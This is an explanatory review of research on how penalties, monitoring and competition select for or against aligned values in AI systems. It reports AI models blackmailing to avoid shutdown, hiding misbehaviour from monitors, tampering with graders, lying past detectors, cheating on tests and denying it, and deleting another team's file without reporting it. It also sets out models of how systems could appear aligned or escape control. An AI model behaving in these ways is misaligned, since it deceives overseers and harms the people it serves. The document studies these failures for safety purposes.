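The best share is 20%, and a short calculation shows why. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. For a lineage with an aligned share f, the part of this average that depends on f is:

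p × ln(f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − cf)

This is highest when f = p/c, which is 0.02/0.1, or 0.2. Rare failures justify only a little insurance, and expensive insurance justifies less.

Lo and Zhao prove that p/c is the most alignment that help after failures can sustain without rewards. The actual share is usually lower:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is negative, the share is zero. The second term is help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third is the lineage's ability to recover without people. Both give a lineage some of the protection without the disadvantage of being aligned. In the example, the share falls from 20% to about 8% if targeting accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9.

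Each of these terms can eliminate alignment by itself. When a lineage depends entirely on people to recover, selection favours some alignment only if s is greater than:

[(1 − p)c + p]/[(1 − p)c + 2p]

In the example, people must target correctly more than about 85.5% of the time to sustain any alignment. When they always target correctly, selection favours alignment only if h_A/h_H is less than p/[(1 − p)c], or about 0.2. Selection therefore doesn't favour alignment in a lineage that can recover a fifth as well by itself as with human help. With a targeting accuracy of 0.9, the limit drops to about 0.06. AI systems could exceed this limit as they become more autonomous, and people could also stop doing the work of targeting if others share the benefit.

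Even the 20% depends on the instances in a lineage behaving independently, so that some are aligned while others are not. Lo and Zhao also consider the case in which all instances in a generation behave the same way. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. Over 49 normal generations, a fully aligned lineage shrinks to about 1/175 of the size of a self-directed one, so help after the failure must favour it by at least 175 to 1, which requires a targeting accuracy of about 99.4%. This case may be more realistic, because copies of one assistant share their weights and instructions.

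Insurance is therefore a weak way to hold a value like candour. An assistant that warns only one user in five about the rent is of little use to the other four. Rewards in normal times can do much more. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of parameters. Without rewards, selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of combinations, but favoured enough alignment for AI to do people more good than harm in only 2.4%. A reward of 0.2 raised the second figure to 36.4%. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration and warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes.

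### Values as a single number

Lo and Zhao's thresholds describe where a population ends up, but in simulations with three sets of parameters, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come close to its final mixture. Markets, laws and training methods would change many times before then. The model also largely leaves out the companies that choose which systems to build. A company can drop an entire lineage at once, or copy a rival's testing practice without waiting for selection to spread it.

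Some of the quantities would be hard to measure even in principle. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of past events from which to estimate how often the kind of shared failure they describe would occur. How much a developer would lose by making an assistant candid is equally uncertain. The developer could compare how many users stay with a candid assistant and with a flattering one, but the result would depend on the users, the task and the rival products available at the time.

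These models reduce a value to a single number, which is their most important omission. They treat a system as aligned or self-directed, or as aligned some fraction of the time. Candour, tact and respect for the user's choice would each have their own cost, loss rate and error rate. If a penalty for flattery made an assistant blunt, this would count as a success in a model that measures only candour.

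*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives each simulated AI model many beliefs and scores each belief separately for how aligned it appears and how valuable it really is. When beliefs could mutate, stronger selection for apparent alignment slightly lowered the final average true value, from −0.058 to −0.083. A stronger push can therefore leave worse systems when they have many beliefs and the signal is imperfect, whereas in the one-number models with accurate judgements it always leaves more aligned systems.

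## When does monitoring select for appearances?

In the penalty models so far, a self-directed system could avoid punishment only if an evaluator made a mistake. Real systems might also avoid punishment by looking aligned when they aren't, or by spreading where evaluators have no control. Lo and Zhao add both possibilities to their model and find that a penalty can then be too strong as well as too weak.

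### Too weak or too strong

The model has four types of system, and each passes its behaviour on to its successors. It leaves out rewards and shared failures, so only costs and penalties affect how fast each type spreads. In the table below, ε is the probability that evaluators misjudge a self-directed or compliant system, and 1 is the number of successors a self-directed system would leave with no penalty.

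| Type | Behaviour | Relative number of successors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts everything into its own spread | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Serves people, at a cost c | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Self-directed, but pays c_D to look aligned | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Self-directed, but pays c_E to spread outside human control | 1 − c_E |

Evaluators always judge display systems to be aligned, and they can't penalise escape systems. A display assistant would seem candid to its evaluators but flatter its users, without necessarily intending to fool anyone. If some systems happen to look better than they are, a penalty for looking bad will make them more common.

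Compliance outgrows self-direction when:

(1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − (1 − ε)π

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives a lower limit on the penalty:

π > c/(1 − 2ε + cε)

Compliance outgrows display when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − c_D, which gives an upper limit:

π < (c_D − c)/[ε(1 − c)]

The condition for outgrowing escape is the same with c_E in place of c_D, so whichever alternative is cheaper sets the upper limit.

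In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces a system's successors by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Compliance then outcompetes display and escape only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
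| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

At a penalty of 0.9, self-directed systems almost disappear in a few generations. But mistaken penalties also reduce the number of successors that compliant systems leave by an average of 9%. Serving people reduces that number further, so compliant systems leave fewer successors than display systems do.

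As display systems replaced compliant ones, the monitoring pass rate would rise towards 100%, because evaluators clear all display systems but only 90% of compliant ones. The change would be slow. If display systems started at 1% of the population and the rest were compliant, they would need about 124 generations to reach half.

Lo and Zhao use a single error rate for both missing a self-directed system and penalising a compliant one. Only the second mistake creates the upper limit. If evaluators never penalised compliant systems, even the maximum penalty would favour compliance, as long as compliance cost less than display and escape. If display costs less than compliance, no penalty can favour compliance.

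Mistaken penalties are a particular problem for candour, because sincere praise can look like flattery. If the bakery plan were sound, a good assistant would say so, but an evaluator who hadn't checked the figures might penalise the assistant for flattery. A heavy penalty could then favour assistants that find fault with every plan.

The thresholds are theoretical conditions, as Lo and Zhao say, and nobody has measured how hard it is for a real system to look candid. But there is evidence that AI systems don't always respond to evaluation by complying. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour rather than stopping it. During a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering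 with the system that graded them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired that behaviour, so it isn't direct evidence that penalties selected for it.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, come closer to testing how an inaccurate evaluator affects the system it evaluates. They trained small language models on about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. A simulated rater preferred lies unless a lie detector had flagged them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

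Under a training method that let the model try out many answers, a detector that caught 57% of lies produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers, while a detector that caught 95% produced one that lied in 8%. If every lie had the same chance of being caught, honesty would earn more on average once the detector caught over a third of them. But the model trained with the weaker detector learned to tell lies that the detector missed, much like the display type in Lo and Zhao's model.

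Honesty depended on how the model was trained as well as on the detector's accuracy. A training method that gave the model less opportunity to experiment held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Keeping the trained model close to an honest starting model also helped. So a developer may be able to use an imperfect evaluator safely by limiting how far the model can search for ways to satisfy it during training.

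The detector flagged about 0.1% of truthful answers when it caught 68% of lies, but about 1% when it caught 91%. In the procedure that Cundy and Gleave studied, a flagged answer goes to a more careful and expensive reviewer, so a false alarm takes up the reviewer's time but doesn't count against an honest answer. By analogy, a second review of flagged systems would raise the upper limit in Lo and Zhao's model, because fewer compliant systems would lose successors by mistake.

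The experiment counted an answer as deceptive if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation, so there was always a definite truth to check against. Candour is harder to judge, because an assistant can flatter the woman with the bakery without saying anything false, by praising her recipes and not mentioning the rent. Cundy and Gleave are also unsure whether their results would hold for much larger models.

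### Better tests or stronger selection

A company that suspects its models are passing tests they should fail could give the tests more weight or make them more accurate. Jonathan Eicher's *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* compares these two responses. Each simulated belief has a true value and a score for how aligned it looks on a test. Only the test score directly affects how many successors a model leaves. A belief is "deceptive" if it does well on the test but has negative true value.

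The accuracy of a test is the correlation, ρ, between these two scores. In the simplest version, both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

(Here π is the mathematical constant, not the penalty.) The share is 25% if the test is uncorrelated with true value, about 10% if the correlation is 0.8, and zero if it is perfect.

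Eicher ran each setting 50 times. With a worthless test, deceptive beliefs made up 35% of the final beliefs on average, because selection kept beliefs that did well on the test, whether or not they were harmful. With a perfect test, none remained. The average true value rose from −0.03 with the worthless test to 0.40 with the perfect one.

Stronger selection mostly brought the population to the same result sooner. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21.4% at every strength tested. The models' average test score ended between 0.39 and 0.43 whether the test was worthless or perfect, so a developer who looked only at those scores couldn't have told which kind of test they had.

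In a later version, beliefs came from three groups. Benign beliefs tended to have high true value and high test scores, neutral ones were low on both, and deceptive ones had high test scores but negative true value. Selection removed neutral beliefs because they did worse on the test, but it did not favor benign beliefs over deceptive ones, since both tended to score well. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% at the end. This probably exaggerates the increase, because some beliefs from the other two groups would also have been harmful and scored well. When the three groups were roughly equal in size, the average true value ended at about zero.

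The last version let the tests change. In one scenario, "adaptive" tests replaced redundant questions with new ones about beliefs that were common in successful models, linked to bad outcomes or poorly covered. In a second, evaluators gradually got better at telling which beliefs had true value. A third combined both changes with mutation, which introduced new beliefs. The table shows how each scenario differed from a baseline without any of these changes.

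| Change | Average test score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tests only | No clear change | −0.060 |
| Improving evaluators only | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, with mutation | No clear change | +0.122 |

Adaptive tests made matters worse when used alone. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may disrupt the population for a while before it adapts. Improving the evaluators lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores, so a company that competes on those scores might prefer its old evaluators. Combining adaptive tests with better evaluators lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering test scores.

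Mutation probably explains part of this result, since better evaluators can do more when there are new beliefs to choose from. Mutation didn't help much without better evaluators. In an earlier version with strong selection, it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value was still negative.

The simulations don't show that adaptive tests contributed anything to the combined result. Eicher didn't try the changes in pairs, so improving evaluators and mutation might have done just as well without adaptive tests. The clearest result, about accuracy, is partly built into the model. If only test scores affect reproduction, true value can improve only to the extent that the scores track it.

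*Value Dynamics*, an online report of a five-week project, found something similar in a small experiment on real language models. The project trained models to have a value, such as a taste for gambling. In each round, a model wrote six answers to each question, a judge picked the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. Two measurements predicted how far the judge's choices would shift the value: how much the six answers differed in the value, and how closely the judge's preferences agreed with it. The product of these measurements is close to the selection term in the Price equation.

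The two measurements, taken from the first round only, predicted the final value with an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 when assuming no change. In one run, after the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, replacing the judge with one that always preferred less risk reversed the climb.

The experiment also suggests that an evaluator's accuracy can change without anyone altering the evaluator. The judge's agreement with the value depended on which answers it saw, and training kept changing those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, this made the value rise in some and fall in others. A developer who had checked a flattery test against careful human judgement would therefore need to repeat the check on later models. The project studied only two small models and two narrow traits, so it provides little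 evidence about how fast an evaluator's accuracy would change with candour.

### Objective criteria

Lo and Zhao treat looking aligned as an alternative to being aligned. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris considers systems that can be useful and deceptive at the same time. Each system has a level of genuine capability and a level of deception, and both add to its fitness:

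fitness = f_C + f_D

Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a system's fitness and deception up to 2. The fittest honest system has a fitness of 10, but an equally capable system that is as deceptive as possible has 12. Harris proves that average fitness approaches 12, so deception must approach its maximum along with capability, even though it contributes much less.

The proof assumes that fitness has an upper bound and that successors inherit capability and deception independently. It also requires every system to have a fixed minimum chance of leaving a "locked" copy, one that produces only more copies of itself, so that the population never loses a gain. For monitoring, the most important assumption is that deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught deception often enough for it to reduce fitness, selection in the same model would favour honesty. The result also might not hold if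 becoming more deceptive made a system less capable.

Harris proposes removing the reward for deception by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Systems would then gain nothing by misleading a human judge. He acknowledges that systems could still exploit loopholes in an automatic score, but argues that this wouldn't specifically favour deceiving people.

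That may work for writing fast software or proving theorems, but it is much harder to apply to nuanced values, which have the fewest objective criteria. An automatic check could determine whether an assistant mentioned the bakery's rent and did the arithmetic correctly, but not easily whether it was tactful or respected the woman's decision to go ahead.

Rewarding only the parts that a machine can check could weaken the rest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for one measurable activity can draw effort away from other valuable ones, as Brennan and colleagues recount. An assistant that was rewarded only for mentioning the rent might mention it bluntly, or keep mentioning it after the user had signed the lease.

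A developer could combine an objective score for the task with a penalty for bad conduct, but Brennan and colleagues show that if the balance is fixed in advance, a valuable enough task can outweigh a rule even in situations where people would never want that. In their model, an agent gives fixed weights to completing a task and following a rule, and it becomes more likely to choose the task as the task's value rises. If the weights are equal and following the rule is worth 3, the agent chooses the task 12% of the time when the task is worth 1, half the time when it is worth 3 and 99% of the time when it is worth 8.

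Waiting for real outcomes would be more objective than asking a rater, but it wouldn't give a clear answer either. The bakery might fail because of a flood, or succeed because the landlord lowered the rent. If the woman decided not to open it, nobody would find out what would have happened.

Objective criteria are probably most promising in test conversations where the developer already knows the facts, as in Cundy and Gleave's examples. A developer could write many business plans with known flaws and some with none, then check whether the assistant finds the flaws without inventing others. The developer could then score part of candour objectively and leave people to judge tact and respect. Selection could still favour deceiving those judges, but only about the qualities they judge.

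### Before raising a penalty

If a developer's assistants still flatter users, Lo and Zhao's formulas show what the developer could change besides increasing the penalty. Each row below changes one number in their example and keeps the others the same.

| Change to the example | Lowest penalty that works | Highest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.556 |
| Evaluators misjudge 5% of systems instead of 10% | 0.110 | No limit |
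| Compliance costs 5% instead of 10% | 0.062 | No limit |
| Display costs 20% instead of 15% | 0.123 | No limit |
| Evaluators misjudge 20% | 0.161 | 0.278 |
| Evaluators misjudge 30% | None works | None works |

If evaluators misjudge more than about 27% of systems, no penalty is large enough to make selection favour compliance. The limit would be about 47% if display and escape were not available to the systems. At an error rate of 30%, raising the penalty shifts the population directly from self-direction to display.

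Developers won't know these numbers exactly, which is a reason for moderate penalties. With the other numbers as in the example, any penalty between 0.161 and 0.278 favours compliance at every error rate from 5% to 20%. A penalty of 0.5 favours compliance at an error rate of 10% but not at 20%.

It therefore makes sense to improve accuracy and reduce the disadvantage of complying before raising penalties. Evaluators could judge candour more accurately if they had the rent, the lease and the woman's own forecast, and if a second person reviewed any answer they marked as flattery. Making the assistant more tactful could reduce the disadvantage of candour, because fewer users would leave when they heard unwelcome news. In Lo and Zhao's example, a penalty of 0.1 was too weak to favour compliance, but it would be strong enough if the disadvantage of complying were halved.

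## What have experiments shown about trained values under pressure?

Formulas can describe how competition might weaken an AI's values, but testing whether it does requires experiments on real language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win customers, votes and attention, then measured how often each one misled people. Both models got better at winning and became less honest on nearly every measure.

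Good behaviour held up better in experiments at Anthropic. Models trained to behave well also did so in situations quite unlike their training, and more training didn't undo this. These results are compatible with El and Zou's, because Anthropic's later training rewarded good behaviour, while El and Zou rewarded whatever an audience liked.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou set up three contests in which a language model wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on both messages and chose one.

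El and Zou trained models in two ways. In the simpler method, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more messages like it. In the other, which they call "text feedback", they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which could show why a message had worked. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new examples of each kind. A third language model compared each message with its source and flagged problems, and human evaluators checked the flags. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

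| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

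The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

Some of the untruths were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone, and one post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Most of the rates were also low. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, but only from one in 60 to one in 21.

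Misleading pitches probably won few of these contests. After training, Llama won about 56% of its sales contests, 6 points more than an even split, but only 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all those pitches had won, they would explain less than a quarter of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. In this setting, a developer might therefore be able to remove misleading pitches before training and keep most of the extra sales, though this is an inference from averages and depends on catching those pitches.

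Qwen's pitches became more misleading even though they hardly sold any better. Some of the dishonesty may therefore be a side effect of training a model on its own sales talk. Training another copy on pitches picked at random would show how much of the dishonesty arises this way.

The audience also couldn't detect and penalise a false claim about silicone, because it saw only the two messages. Giving the audience the product description would be a simple change to the environment and would test whether informed customers select for honesty.

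### Teaching a model why

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests based on fictional scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. Their main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and averaged its results on three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

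| Extra training | Share of tests in which the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 scenes much like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenes, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advises people on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
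| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The result in the second row surprised the researchers. All 10,000 scenes showed the assistant resisting a temptation very like the ones in the tests, yet training on them had little effect. To get the better answers in the third row, the researchers gave a model instructions such as to oppose deception and be open about its uncertainty, then removed the instructions before training on its answers. Those answers explained why the assistant was behaving well.

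The advice conversations worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The assistant has nothing to gain and no action to take, yet this training changed what the model did when it faced temptation itself. The conversations are also fairly similar to the one about the bakery, in which a good answer depends on weighing several things for someone else.

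A model could do well on three tests without behaving well in general, so Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on scenes like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on audits unlike the training. Anthropic had used such scenes to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A company that relied on the blackmail test would no longer have detected the problem, though most of it remained.

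Anthropic also trained models on documents about its "constitution", a statement of how Claude should act and why, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. One set of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding it reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

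Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and any stories about kind AI systems might be enough.

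### What happens after more training

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether trained values survive further training. They prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only ordinary training, and the other three had also trained on documents about the constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead and continued to improve.

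This is good evidence that the effect lasts, but the reinforcement learning used tasks that Anthropic had designed to make models less harmful. In Price equation terms, selection and the earlier training pushed in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat where its training encourages cheating. A harder test would teach a model the constitution and then train it to win El and Zou's sales contest.

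The range of training tasks also mattered. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chat, which worked for chatbots but not for systems that send emails and run programs. The researchers varied the instructions in some chat exercises and added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Models trained on the resulting mixture improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, which suggests that even superficial variety in an artificial setting can help.

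Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about how well such training generalizes. He wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, and he gives no numbers for it. But his team, which studies what happens inside models, investigates cases in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, so it sees failures that a study of one successful method would leave out.

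Some newer results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to fix ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

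Both Lindsey and Chen and colleagues could be right. The ten problems all had public tests that an agent could use to check whether its latest idea had worked, and developers have no such test for most of what they mean by good character. If that explains the difference, faults that someone already knows how to measure may be quick and easy to repair, while repairing tactful candour would take longer because someone would first have to build a good test for it.

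### Which traits travel together

Training a model on advice about other people's dilemmas can affect whether it resorts to blackmail, though the two seem to have little in common. The persona selection model, which treats the assistant as one of a language model's many characters, may explain why. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests asking of any training example what sort of character would give this answer to this request. On this view, training on the example makes the assistant more like that character, including in ways the example doesn't show.

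Traits that tend to occur together in the people and fictional characters in a model's training data should therefore also occur together in the model. For example, models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. People who slip security holes into other people's programs are more likely than most to be malicious. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

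One version of the idea treats training as evidence about which character the assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a 90% chance to the assistant being an honest friend and 10% to its being a flatterer. The honest friend would praise an unsound business plan 5% of the time and the flatterer 95%. After one example in which the assistant praises such a plan, the chance that it is a flatterer becomes:

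(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

But if the user in the example had asked only for encouragement before a difficult meeting, the honest friend might also have praised the plan, say 90% of the time. The chance that the assistant was a flatterer would then stay at about 10%, so the same words would no longer be evidence of flattery.

The prediction about context has held up in experiments, although real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, a technique they call "inoculation prompting", the model no longer became malicious in other ways. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. Kutasov and colleagues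 reversed the idea by putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers. This reduced misbehaviour further, presumably because good behaviour despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character.

Learning to cheat may affect a model's other behaviour, as learning to write insecure code can. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that Anthropic researchers found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If the persona account is right, a developer who can't remove every loophole from training exercises could limit the damage by telling the model that using them is acceptable there. The model would still learn to exploit loopholes, but it would have less reason to become dishonest elsewhere.

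For someone who designs a training environment, how the assistant gives an answer can matter as much as the answer. Marks and colleagues give the example of an assistant with confidential instructions, which a developer could train to say either that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and they predict that training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. By the same reasoning, a developer who doesn't want an assistant to give financial advice should train it to decline openly instead of pretending to have noticed nothing wrong with a business.

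The persona account doesn't fit every result. When El and Zou trained Llama to win attention on social media, it encouraged harmful behaviour more often but spread disinformation less often, whereas one might expect a character who craves attention to do more of both.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. One possibility they describe is especially relevant to commercial pressure. If a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that holds a particular user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if each character was sincere and didn't have engagement as a goal, so a developer who tested the characters one at a time would find nothing wrong.

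Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the assistant would do a probability puzzle, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the model from before assistant training typically gave about even odds. The difference hints that assistant training can give a model preferences that affect what it writes for characters other than the assistant, but Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles anything.

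### Cheating rates across models

AI agents built on current models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of this behavior, in December 2026. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

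| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the most capable models had the lowest rates of cheating, which shows that capable agents don't inevitably cheat often.

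The figures can't show which part of a model's environment made the difference, because developers use different training text, exercises, scoring rules and monitoring, and the models differ in ability. A model might cheat less because its developer penalised cheating, its training exercises had fewer loopholes, it was good enough at the tasks not to need a shortcut, or it recognised that it was being tested. Company policy alone can't explain the results, because one of the two Google models in the table cheated nearly eight times as often as the other.

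*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how instructions affect cheating by changing only the instructions. Kouremetis gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts checked for cheating. With the ordinary instructions, models cheated in 33% of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%.

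So the deployment environment can make a large difference without retraining. But four of the models cheated more with stricter instructions than without them. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test. As with penalties for flattery, discouraging one kind of bad behavior can make another more likely.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much cheating raises pass rates. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A developer who chose between models by their pass rates would therefore select partly for cheating. Some earlier audits had found much less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of the records examined, so a developer could easily have thought the problem too small to matter.

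### Do good values pull themselves back?

Some researchers think good values may need much less upkeep than these experiments suggest. In 2017, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a well-known version of this argument about systems that accept correction from people. He argued that a system that sincerely wanted to be correctable would help its developers find and fix its remaining faults, so they would only need to get its values roughly right at first. Researchers call this a "basin of attraction" because values that started close enough to the right ones would move toward them.

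The final rewrite in the advice study is probably the best evidence for a basin in these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for users, then reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its own answer to fit. A model trained on the original advice misbehaved in 19% of tests, while one trained on the rewritten advice misbehaved in about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 itself misbehaved in 22%. A model with substantial faults therefore produced training material that removed most of them, roughly as the argument predicts.

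But people had written the constitution, designed the procedure and decided to train on the result. The same researchers also tried selecting examples with the scoring model Anthropic was using in training at the time, and this did even worse than the method that left misbehaviour at 15%. They think the scoring model, like Claude at that point, had a poor sense of how an assistant should behave in those situations. The pull towards better values seems to have come largely from comparing answers with a written standard. If so, the bowl is itself a constructed niche, and somebody has to keep the standard up to date.

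Another objection is that bad values could have basins too. If traits change together, one dishonest habit can lead to others, as happened with the insecure code. An assistant that has begun to flatter people might also praise its own flattering answers when a developer asks it to review them. In the *Value Dynamics* runs, chance decided whether a value rose or fell, which looks more like two basins separated by a ridge than a single basin.

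A value also can't recover unless it affects the next round of training. An assistant might tend to be candid, but it doesn't choose the raters or what they reward. El and Zou instructed their models to be truthful, but this did not stop the drift.

Models' answers about whether they want to keep their values and would welcome correction are weak evidence of how stable those values are, partly because developers train models on questions like these. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, trained one of their four model versions to answer questions about its own values in line with the constitution. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a much better-behaved model.

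Models can also be wrong about much simpler facts about themselves. Marks and colleagues mention one that claimed to be wearing a navy blue blazer and another that said it had run code on its own MacBook. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

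Self-reports carry some information. Among models that had trained on documents about the constitution, those that gave better answers to open questions about their values also tended to blackmail less often. But a model could describe candour well and still lose it under pressure. A more direct test of the basin argument would be to train a candid assistant to flatter people slightly, then return it to ordinary training that neither rewards nor penalises flattery, and see whether its candour comes back.

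## Can AI agents keep one another aligned?

Developers build most of an AI system's niche, but the other AI agents it deals with are also part of that niche. If agents refused to do business with any agent that had stopped serving people, selection would favour alignment without a human evaluator judging each system. The agents would then maintain their own niche, much as earthworms maintain the soil they live in.

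*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) explores this idea, though not under the name "niche construction", using evolutionary game theory and simulated farms run by language models. In the simulations, agents that policed one another stayed aligned for longer, but alignment declined under every set of rules tested.

### The farming game

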